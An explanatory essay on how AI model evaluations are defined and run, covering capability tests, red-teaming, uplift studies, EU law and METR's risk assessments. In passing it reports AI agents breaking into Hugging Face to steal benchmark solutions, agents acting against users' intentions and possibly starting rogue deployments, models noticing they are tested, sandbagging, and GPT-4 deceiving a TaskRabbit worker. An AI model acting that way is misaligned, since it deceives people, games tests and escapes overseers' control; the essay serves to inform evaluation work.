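# What counts as an AI model evaluation: capability tests, red-teaming and uplift studies

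## What an AI evaluation is made of

An AI model evaluation is a systematic assessment of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can achieve with its help. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers carry out evaluations, and developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and which protections to put around it. Evaluations take very different forms. One evaluator runs an automated quiz, another invites biologists to try to get dangerous advice from a chatbot, and another recruits volunteers and gives the model to only some of them. Some specialists use "evaluation" only for tests like the quiz, while others use it for all three.

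Safety evaluations mostly concern frontier models. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a guide to company safety policies, uses this term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, summarising documents and answering questions about chemistry. Developers train such a model on enormous quantities of text, images and other data, which produces a vast set of numbers called the model's weights. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second International AI Safety Report, the model learns its tasks from data and does not follow hand-written instructions. As a result, no one has a complete list of its abilities when training ends.

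### The model and the system around it

Most users only ever deal with a system, which is one or more models plus the software that makes them usable. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and processing of inputs and outputs. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers.

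The difference between a model and the system built around it affects what a tester measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra protections that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser protections, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted get direct access to it. The same question about a virus might therefore get a full answer from Mythos and none from Fable. Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. When it blocks a request, Anthropic serves a reply from an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A tester who asks Fable 5.2 biology questions may therefore be grading answers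 from Opus 5.

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends testing both the system and the model. The public will use the system, but someone who gets past the filter or steals the weights can use the model without that protection.

### Why developers test before release

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives as a central reason for testing that a developer might unintentionally train a model with skills in deception, hacking or weapons design. The UK government observed that people often discover what a model can do only after millions have used it and companies have built it into their products. By then, users already have access to any dangerous ability, and a developer that has published the model's weights cannot recall them. Testing before release is one of several checkpoints, because a thief can steal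 an unreleased model and the developer's own staff can use it. The government's guide also recommends tests during training and after release.

Evaluation results have already changed how companies release models. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The developers did this without having established that the models would give such help.

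Developers publish their findings in safety reports. Anthropic releases a system card with each new model and periodically publishes a risk report that covers all its models and describes its protections in detail. Other developers publish model cards. Readers need to know a few concepts to understand the scores in these documents.

A threat model is a stated account of who might cause harm, with what resources and by what steps. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use an existing type of weapon. The other concerns a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new weapon and, without AI help, would have to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists. A test suited to one threat model may provide little evidence about the other.

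A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger protection. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach that level, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its protections accordingly. A model can reach different thresholds in different subjects. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is Critical for cybersecurity but only "High", a lower level, for biology and chemistry.

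In 2023 the UK government wanted thresholds concrete enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. That has proved hard. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the company's threshold for known weapons, and it treats Mythos 5.1 as though it does.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are in the model itself, which the developer has trained to refuse certain requests. Others are in the system around it, such as programs that scan conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones, or rules about who gets access.

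Safeguards complicate testing, because a model that refuses a question scores the same as one that does not know the answer. Developers therefore measure ability with a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals. The UK government's guide recommended giving outside evaluators such versions too. Mythos 5.1 is not quite a helpful-only model. Anthropic describes it in one passage as having no safeguards and in others as having more permissive ones, and it found that refusals could lower scores on several of its biology tests. For those tests, some scores in the Mythos 5.1 card come from a slightly different model, an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Even that snapshot refused, or did worse than it could, on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic judges the effect on its conclusions to be insignificant, which may well be right.

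### The parts of an evaluation

In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's warning that its next models could enable people with no scientific background to create dangerous biological agents. Evaluators have approached in many ways the question of whether a model could help an untrained person carry out a dangerous laboratory task. Asking about an untrained person is already a choice about whom to consider. OpenAI's warning concerned people with no scientific background, whereas Anthropic's threat model starts from people with something like a science degree, and a model might help one group but not the other.

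CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides evaluation design into deciding what to measure, how to measure it and what the results mean. It helps to divide an evaluation more finely, into six parts: the object tested, the task, the elicitation, the scoring rule, the comparison, and the inference someone draws from the score. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the tests in Anthropic's system card, illustrates all six.

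The object is whatever the evaluator tests, and a name such as "Claude" is not specific enough to identify it. Here it was Mythos 5.1, although several scores in this group of tests come from the helpful-only snapshot. The task is a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, software and extra training that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's full ability. It can change a score even when the questions stay the same. Anthropic had recently updated its version of the virology test to let newer models use their longer reasoning settings. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version but trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 on the updated one. Anthropic does not regard gaps of this size as meaningful, so a lead of two or three points probably shouldn't be read as a real difference between models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that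 even small differences in the wording of a prompt can produce large differences in a score.

The scoring rule turns the model's output into a result. Scoring is easy for multiple-choice questions, where Anthropic reports the average over all attempts, but much harder for designs and plans. Another test in the same card measures whether a model can design pieces of DNA that would get past the screening checks of companies that make DNA to order. A program scores the designs, and Anthropic acknowledges that the program may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would not function in a living cell. The company intends to drop the test. Human judges can disagree. When three chemistry experts rated the help they had received from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, two rated it as comparable to help from a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0.

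A score also needs a point of comparison. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology test, well above the 0.221 average of the human experts who took it. For two longer virology tasks, Anthropic instead used a fixed threshold of 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Neither comparison shows how much the model adds to what a person could find without it. To measure that, the Frontier Model Forum suggests comparing an AI system with ordinary web search, and a study of human participants needs a control group that works without the AI being tested. The Forum does not recommend this kind of comparison for every evaluation. If the concern is whether a system shows harmful bias at all, it makes little sense to excuse the bias because an alternative is just as bad.

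The last part of an evaluation is the inference from the score to a claim about the world, and most of the disagreement is about this step. The scores show that Mythos 5.1 answered these questions better than the experts did, but they don't establish that it could help an untrained person carry out a dangerous procedure. Such a person would have to know what to ask, notice when an answer was wrong, and then do the physical work. The system card has some evidence on whether users notice wrong answers. The people who probed the model for Anthropic found order-of-magnitude errors and doses that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such mistakes, while those who didn't carried them forward. CSET describes the general problem as one of relying on proxies for the risk, since nobody is going to carry out a biological attack as a test. Anthropic cautiously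 infers that its automated virology tests, together with its other evidence, support the view that the model may cross the threshold for known weapons.

A newer reason to be careful when drawing inferences is that a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that, among recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the most likely to say they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

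### One laboratory question, three tests

An evaluator can approach the laboratory question by giving the model an exam on the procedure, which tests whether it has the relevant knowledge. The evaluator can also ask an expert, such as a virologist, to try to extract a workable plan from the model and judge how good it is. This shows how much help a skilled and persistent person can get and, if the safeguards are switched on, whether they hold. Or the evaluator can recruit untrained people, set them a harmless task that requires similar skills, give only some of them the model, and compare how far they get. This is the only method that tests the kind of person the question is about. The three methods measure different things, so their results may disagree. For example, a model could do very well on the exam but be useless to a beginner who can't follow its instructions, or do poorly on hard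 exam questions but patiently guide beginners through the simple steps where they usually fail.

### How the word entered safety work

In machine learning, evaluating a model long meant mainly running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers can rerun on many models. CSET compares this to a student sitting an exam in class. By the early 2020s, there were also established tests for properties other than skill, such as racial and gender bias, truthfulness, toxic language and the recitation of copyrighted text.

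The May 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues proposed extending this set of tools to extreme risks, which it defined as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper described model evaluation, very broadly, as "empirical assessment of a model's properties". It separated tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities from tests of whether it has the propensity to use them harmfully, which it called alignment evaluations. It also proposed that a sufficiently worrying result should be grounds for delaying a training run or holding back a release, a purpose benchmark scores had seldom served.

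Some of this work had already begun. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release for the ability to spread and sustain themselves without human help. While testing GPT-4, the team used it to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. OpenAI and its outside testers had tested GPT-4's ability to buy certain chemicals. Shevlane and colleagues wanted both automatic methods and methods with human participants, and they counted the deliberate search for a model's failures as part of evaluation. They also warned against trusting the results too much, and called evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

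The guide that the UK government published that October described model evaluations as a source of quantitative, easily replicable measurements. It treated red-teaming, in which testers act as an adversary to search for failures, as an alternative approach.

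## Narrow and broad definitions of evaluation

Specialists still disagree about whether evaluation includes red-teaming, as Shevlane and colleagues and the UK government did in 2023. In the narrow sense, an evaluation is a repeatable, scored test of the model itself, while in the broad sense it is any systematic assessment of an AI model or system, by any method. Many published definitions fall in between. They differ on what an evaluator may examine (a model, a product, its users or a whole company) and whether the evaluator has to give the model a task.

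### Definitions in current use

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) gives the fullest account of the disagreement. The paper proposes standards for trials in which researchers assign participants by chance to work with or without an AI system and compare the results. Its glossary describes evaluation as a contested umbrella term for every systematic way of assessing what an AI system can do, how it behaves, how safe it is and what "real-world effects" it has. The term covers benchmarks, red-teaming and randomised trials.

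The glossary has a separate entry for "evals", the shorthand of developers and safety researchers. According to this entry, the term most often means benchmark evaluations in industry, although some organisations also use it for red-teaming and studies of people. The entry cites no survey of usage, and the paper's contributors have an interest in the matter because the narrow usage leaves out the trials they promote. Their warning holds however common that usage is, because a model that "passes evals" may have answered a fixed set of questions well without anyone having checked what its users can do with it.

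The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), whose advisers include nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, also defines the term broadly. Its glossary defines evaluations as systematic assessments of the performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts of a model or system, before or after deployment. The first edition (2025) had almost the same definition but added that evaluations can include benchmarking, red-teaming and audits. The 2026 entry drops that list, which leaves unclear whether an audit counts.

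Some researchers define evaluation more narrowly. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a study of the government bodies that test advanced AI, defined evaluations as techniques and procedures that "test AI systems across tasks to understand their behavior and capabilities". This definition requires giving the system a task, so reading a company's records or interviewing its staff would not qualify. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) similarly defined safety evaluations as empirical assessments of whether a system has dangerous properties, and excluded the monitoring of released models from its scope.

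*An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (2024) is near the other extreme. Its definition of system evaluation includes benchmarking, testing, verification, validation, and the assessment of risks and impacts, but it requires the assessor to use predefined criteria or general benchmarks. Someone who probes a model for unanticipated failures has no such criteria at the start, so the definition may exclude some red-teaming, even though it covers a study of a product's long-term effects on society.

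*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends "evaluation" to cover companies as well as AI. It defines the term as any activity that measures, describes or analyses the characteristics of AI models and systems, or of the organisations that run them. It defines verification separately, as checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. It uses "assessment" as the umbrella term for both. In the 2024 framework, evaluation is the umbrella term, and it includes verification and risk assessment.

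### Tests of the model and tests of its effects

CSET divides safety evaluations into two kinds by what the evaluator measures. Model safety evaluations examine only a model's outputs, to establish whether it can do something. Contextual safety evaluations test whether the model is useful to somebody by examining how access to it changes real-world outcomes, such as what its users do or decide. For biological weapons, a model evaluation could test whether the model can write a technically sound protocol, while a contextual evaluation could test whether people can plan an attack faster with the model than without it.

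CSET puts capability tests and benchmarks in the model group, and red-teaming and uplift studies in the contextual group. Uplift studies clearly belong there, since they measure people. Red-teaming is a less clear fit, because when a tester finds a wording that gets past a model's refusals, the result is an output of the model, not a measured change in a user's behaviour. CSET reasons that red-teaming shows what a hostile person could do with the model, and that the results depend on human factors such as the tester's expertise and even mood. This reasoning suits an expert who spends a day attacking a chatbot, but it applies poorly to a program that generates thousands of attacks automatically.

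The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* instead groups red-teaming with benchmarks, as a method for evaluating models and systems, and puts studies of people in a separate category. Both groupings are defensible, since this one is based on what is tested and the other on who does the testing. But "three contextual evaluations" in a company's report would mean different things under the two schemes.

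### Method and objective

The Forum's taxonomy classifies each evaluation by method and by objective. The methods are benchmark evaluations, red-teaming exercises and controlled trials. The objectives are maximal capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations and uplift studies. A maximal capability evaluation uses every available means of elicitation to find the most a model can do before the developer adds protections. A safeguard evaluation measures what harmful ability remains once the protections are in place.

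Separating these two axes is useful because one method can serve several objectives. An evaluator might ask a helpful-only model a set of dangerous biology questions to measure its knowledge, then ask the finished product the same questions to count how many answers the safeguards block. Both are benchmark evaluations, but a low score means that the model lacks the knowledge in the first test and that the safeguards are working in the second. Red-teamers can also test a model with or without its safeguards.

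"Controlled trials" sit on the method axis because they are a research design, while "uplift studies" sit on the objective axis because they are defined by the question they are meant to answer. In the Forum's account, a controlled trial divides people into a treatment group, which typically has access to the AI, and a control group. An uplift study tests whether AI helps people do harm beyond what they could manage without it, "typically" through a controlled trial. That qualifier leaves room for weaker designs. An evaluator could test the same people before and after giving them the model, with no control group, and still call the work an uplift study. A controlled trial can also be used to measure the effect of safeguards, by giving both groups the same model and switching the safeguards on for only one.

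The separation is sound, but the listed objectives overlap. Maximal capability evaluations test a model with its safeguards off, while safeguard evaluations test it with them on. Uplift studies differ from both because they measure human performance. But every uplift study has to use a model with safeguards either on or off, so it overlaps with one of the other two objectives. The Forum's comparison table has columns for maximal capability and safeguards but none for uplift. Uplift studies also fit poorly with the Forum's general definition, under which safety evaluations aim to measure the capabilities or behaviours "of a model or system". A tidier scheme would record separately whether the safeguards were on and whether the outcome measured was a model's answer or a person's performance.

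The labels also leave out much that a reader needs. "Uplift study" describes a study's aim but not its design, which is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids it as a main term. Even a "controlled trial", as the Forum defines it, need not assign participants to groups at random.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, preferred the word "assessment" in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) and sorted assessments by the argument they support. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one already evaluated. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than a model its developer judged safe to release, the developer may infer that the new model poses less risk. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific ability that experts think would remove an obstacle to serious harm. Both can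 use a benchmark, so neither method nor objective alone would distinguish them.

### What European law counts as model evaluation

The definition has legal consequences in the European Union. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which currently means models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). These providers must perform "model evaluation" according to "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which expressly includes adversarial testing. The Act's treatment of red-teaming is therefore closer to that of Shevlane and colleagues than to that of the UK guide.

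According to CSET (2025), Article 55 also requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep their models secure. These duties are separate, so a company cannot meet the duty to evaluate by reporting incidents, or the duty to assess risk by publishing an evaluation score.

The Act leaves much of the detail open, and the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) fills it in for companies that choose to sign. The Code's glossary entry for "model evaluation" is surprisingly thin. It describes a technique for assessing systemic risk that is usable at every stage of the assessment, and stops there. The substance is in Measure 3.2. Signatories must evaluate a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects, where affordances are features of its setup, such as the tools it can use. The measure gives these examples of methods:

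- question-and-answer sets, task-based evaluations and benchmarks
- red-teaming and other adversarial testing
- human uplift studies
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it
- simulations
- proxy evaluations, which stand in for tests that would involve classified material

The list is broad. It includes model organisms, which need not be versions of a product the company plans to sell, and experiments on people. A signatory could count an uplift study towards Measure 3.2 but does not have to run one, because the listed methods are only examples. The measure does require open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so running only a fixed set of questions would not be enough.

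Other research falls outside the measure on model evaluations. The Code lists literature reviews, market analyses, expert panels, public surveys and studies of past incidents under Measure 3.1, as "model-independent information". Companies must use this information when they design their evaluations, but it cannot replace them. Risk modelling, risk estimation and monitoring after release have separate measures.

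Appendix 3 sets the standard for the full assessment that a signatory carries out before putting a model on the market. Results must be accurate within the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Evaluators must be at least as good at eliciting the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and must test safeguards under attack. They must also have enough time, and the appendix gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. Qualified outsiders must also run evaluations, unless the signatory searches for them and finds none, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published.

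Narrow tests can help a company avoid an outside evaluation through the exception for similarly safe models. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference model on a set of lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the company must know of no other reason to think the risk has grown. The Code also permits "lighter-touch" model evaluations during a model's life, such as automated tests, which need not meet Appendix 3. An automated test counts as a model evaluation for that purpose, but a company could not present it as the rigorous evaluation required before release.

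Signing the Code has an advantage, but its size is a little unclear. CSET describes a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will treat adherence to the Code as showing compliance with the Act. Under the Code's own text, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Meta announced that it would not sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show that they do in some other way. The list in Measure 3.2 does not bind them, though CSET expects the Code to indicate how much rigour regulators will look for.

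### Activities at the outer edge

The definitions differ on five activities: auditing a company, monitoring a model after release, analysing an incident, studying the effects of AI on society, and judging the overall risk. The table shows whether the wording of each definition covers each activity. "Partly" means that the wording covers some of the activity, and "unclear" means that the wording is not specific enough to tell.

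| Definition | Audit of a company | Monitoring after release | Incident analysis | Study of social effects | Overall risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Evals" in the sense of benchmarks | No | No | No | No | No |
| *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* | No | Only if it includes new tests | Only if it includes new tests | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum (evaluations before release) | No | No | No | Partly | No |
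| AI Office ("model evaluation" in the Code) | No | No, a separate measure | No, a separate duty | Partly | No, the larger process |
| CSET | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Bengio and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
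| Brundage and colleagues | Yes, together with verification | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Most of the definitions exclude company audits because they define evaluation as something done to a model or system. Brundage and colleagues include companies because they worry about what they call abstraction errors, where someone examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model the public never uses can still cause harm, and no test of the model shows how well the company guards the weights or who can overrule the safety team.

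Companies have begun to use "evaluation" in the broad sense, at least in job titles. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the outside "embedded evaluators" that the two developers have agreed to admit. Much of their work at Anthropic would be closer to auditing than to testing, since they would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models.

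Evaluation and monitoring can both take place after a model is deployed. Bengio and colleagues allow evaluations after deployment, and they separately define post-deployment monitoring as tracking a model's impact and performance in real use. A team that checks every month how often a released chatbot gives harmful answers would fit both definitions. A workable distinction is that an evaluator sets the tasks, whereas someone who monitors a model observes the tasks that users bring to it. Even with this distinction, monitoring can include evaluations. The monitoring methods in the AI Office's Code include model evaluations run by the wider community, and signatories must generally give independent evaluators free access to released models for this purpose.

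An incident analysis starts from something that has already happened. Under the Code, a company has two to fifteen days to make its first report, depending on the harm, and must investigate the root cause. One incident in 2026 also involved a planned test. Internal OpenAI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the response from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR proposed that investigators be able to run the models involved to find out, among other things, whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators can't learn this from the logs, so they have to put the model in those circumstances and observe it, which is a propensity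 test.

It is often hard to tell which model a study of social effects is about. A study of how chatbots affect employment in one country would cover many products and several versions of each. It would count as studying "real-world effects", but its findings would be of little use in deciding whether to release a particular model. Bengio and colleagues use a different term, "ecosystem monitoring", for studying the real-world uses and impacts of AI systems. Measure 3.2 of the Code covers effects, but only where the company is evaluating its own model. Interviews and surveys about the effects of AI models in general fall under Measure 3.1.

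Overall risk assessment is the activity that people most easily mistake for evaluation, because the two often appear in the same document. To estimate how probable and how severe a harm would be, as the Code requires, a signatory combines evaluation results with scenarios, incident reports and information about how people use the model. The estimate depends on judgements about attackers, safeguards and the wider world, which no test of the model measures.

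### How METR went beyond single models

METR's work has broadened in the same way. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR grew out of ARC Evals, the team that tested GPT-4 in 2023, and that its name stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that its risk assessments developed out of its longstanding work evaluating advanced models. By then METR was describing its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as both an evaluation and a risk assessment, which suggests that it regarded them as two different things.

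METR now lists the two kinds of work separately on its website. The model evaluation reports each cover one or two named models or model families, such as Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The risk assessment exercises are identified by date, February to March and August to October 2026. The first exercise produced the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which METR calls "entity-based rather than model-specific". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI.

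METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Capability tests can show much about means, or which harmful actions an agent can take. For motive, METR could draw on recorded misbehaviour, and The Decoder reports that it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Opportunity depends on whether the company's security and monitoring would stop the attempt, so METR also needed information about the company. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

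A test of one model could not have supported that conclusion. But the wider scope made METR dependent on the companies for its evidence. Each company could redact non-public information about itself and could withdraw without public notice. METR also acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Running a public benchmark on a released model requires fewer such concessions.

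Some of METR's other work in 2026 was even further from testing. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in the section of Anthropic's February risk report about AI speeding up AI research. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey about the use of Anthropic's models had problems with its sample size and question framing. The reviewers also had a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, this is closer to verification than to evaluation.

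In a report that drew wide attention in November, METR examined how fast Anthropic's research was moving. METR had access to internal research data for eleven weeks, according to *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, from the Swedish outlet Omni. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes the main finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. A rate of progress describes a series of models and the organisation that makes them. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning or repeat the study.

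### The case for a narrow term

Supporters of a narrow definition can argue that it makes the term more informative. If "evaluation" always meant a repeatable, scored test, readers would know from the word alone that somebody had given a specific model a set of tasks and marked the results by a stated rule. A sceptic could rerun the test, and a developer could compare this year's model with last year's. METR's verdict on rogue deployments allows neither. Another assessor with the same evidence might reasonably have judged the agents more or less dangerous. The verdict still has value, but it is a different kind of statement, and "risk assessment" is already a good name for it.

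The best objection to the narrow definition is that one can require repeatability without reserving the word "evaluation" for repeatable tests. The Code requires reproducible results from every rigorous model evaluation, including red-teaming and uplift studies. Researchers can repeat a randomised trial with new participants if they know exactly what the first team did. Benchmarks are also less stable than the narrow definition suggests. For example, Anthropic's updated virology test reversed the ranking of two models.

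This objection holds for randomised trials but only partly for red-teaming, which is harder to repeat. Developers usually try to fix the flaws that testers find, and a second team will try different things. A precise vocabulary should mark this difference in repeatability, but "benchmark" already does, so "evaluation" may not need to.

### The case for a broad term

The argument for a broad definition is that a narrow one can hide missing evidence. Suppose a company announces that its model has passed all its evaluations. If "evaluations" means only benchmarks, the announcement can be true and sound complete even though nobody has attacked the safeguards, studied any users or looked at the company's security.

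A narrow definition of evaluation can leave out important evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes understanding real-world capabilities and risks from laboratory evaluations as a persistent challenge. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) adds a more basic limit. A test can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but it can't rule out abilities it fails to find. Anyone deciding whether to release a model therefore needs other kinds of evidence, and a broad definition keeps that evidence under consideration.

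A broad definition of evaluation can also hide gaps in testing. A company that has only run a single quiz has "evaluated" its model in the broad sense, but readers may assume it also ran trials and audits. The danger would be greater in law, because if a literature review counted as model evaluation, a provider could claim to have met its duty without testing anything.

This objection seems to me decisive against relying on the word "evaluation". The Code avoids the problem by listing model evaluation, monitoring, risk estimation and incident reporting as separate obligations, so it is easy to see when one is missing, whatever anyone calls it. "Evaluation" in the broad sense is still a convenient name for the whole field, as long as each result is also labelled with its method.

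## Capability tests: measuring what a model can do

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best. The evaluator sets a task, supplies tools and instructions that seem likely to bring out the model's full ability, and records how far it gets. Many of the clearest examples come from hacking, where the evaluator can build a harmless copy of the target and it is usually obvious whether an attack worked.

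### One test, step by step

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before and after release. Much of its work on hacking uses cyber ranges, which AISI describes as expert-built simulated networks used to measure whether a model can carry out a whole attack on its own. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines, according to The Decoder.

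The evaluator first chooses a task to represent a threat. In The Last Ones, the threat is an intruder who already has access to a company's network and wants to take it over. The test network is small and weakly defended, and AISI deliberately left a route for the attacker to find. A success is therefore much stronger evidence about companies with poor security than about well-protected ones.

Evaluators also have to choose which version of the model to test, since refusals can hide its ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls it standard for cybersecurity evaluations to run models without the released product's cyber safeguards. The stage of training matters too. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a benchmark may reveal little about a model that has not yet been fine-tuned, or trained further for particular uses.

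The next step is elicitation, in which the evaluator writes the instructions, picks the tools and usually runs the model inside a scaffold (also called a harness). This software passes the result of each command back to the model so that it can keep working for hours. The evaluator also sets a budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI set a budget of 100 million tokens for its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

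A model's outputs vary by chance, so one attempt is not enough to measure what it can do. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If GPT-5.5's true success rate is 30%, an evaluator who ran it once would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail.

Evaluators can summarise repeated attempts by the average success rate, here 30%, or by the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 97% for GPT-5.5 with ten attempts. Which figure matters depends on the threat model. The chance of at least one success is the relevant figure if an attacker can retry unnoticed, and the average is the relevant one if the first failure locks the attacker out.

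Scoring a range is fairly simple, since the model either reaches the final goal or doesn't. An evaluator can also count the steps it completed, which distinguishes a model that stalls at step 3 from one that stalls at step 30. When a score is low, the Forum advises developers to check whether the model refused or was "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming) before they conclude that it lacks the ability.

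Finally, the evaluator compares the score with a baseline. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. This estimate is a useful human baseline, but it is not the measured time of a group of experts. Even a measured baseline depends on who the people were, how long they had and what tools they could use.

Comparing a score with a capability threshold takes more judgement. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity refers partly to real-world systems, so successes on a simulated network, however many, don't directly show that a model has reached it. When OpenAI announced its preliminary tests of GPT-6 Astra, it said only that it could not rule out the Critical level.

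### Question sets, long tasks and simulated environments

The easiest capability tests to run are sets of questions with known answers. Evaluators can run them quickly and repeat them on every new model. The Forum's examples include the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which tests knowledge that might interest someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The Forum wants these benchmarks to correlate with broader abilities, to keep separating stronger models from weaker ones, and to give stable results when someone rewords the questions.

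A model can know a great deal and still fail at work that takes many steps. Evaluators therefore also set long tasks in which the model uses tools, for example to run programs and read their output. SWE-bench, a common choice when the Forum wrote its report in 2025, tests whether models can resolve issues that people have reported in real software projects. The testing company Irregular tests hacking with a suite called FrontierCyber, which uses real systems grouped by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), against 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026. If we treat the challenges as a random sample of such tasks, the margins of error are about six and five percentage points, respectively, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

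A capability benchmark is called saturated when the best models score close to 100%, because it can no longer measure improvement or distinguish between those models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which SecurityWeek describes as a measure of whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. The usual remedy is to make the benchmark harder. noze's blog post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

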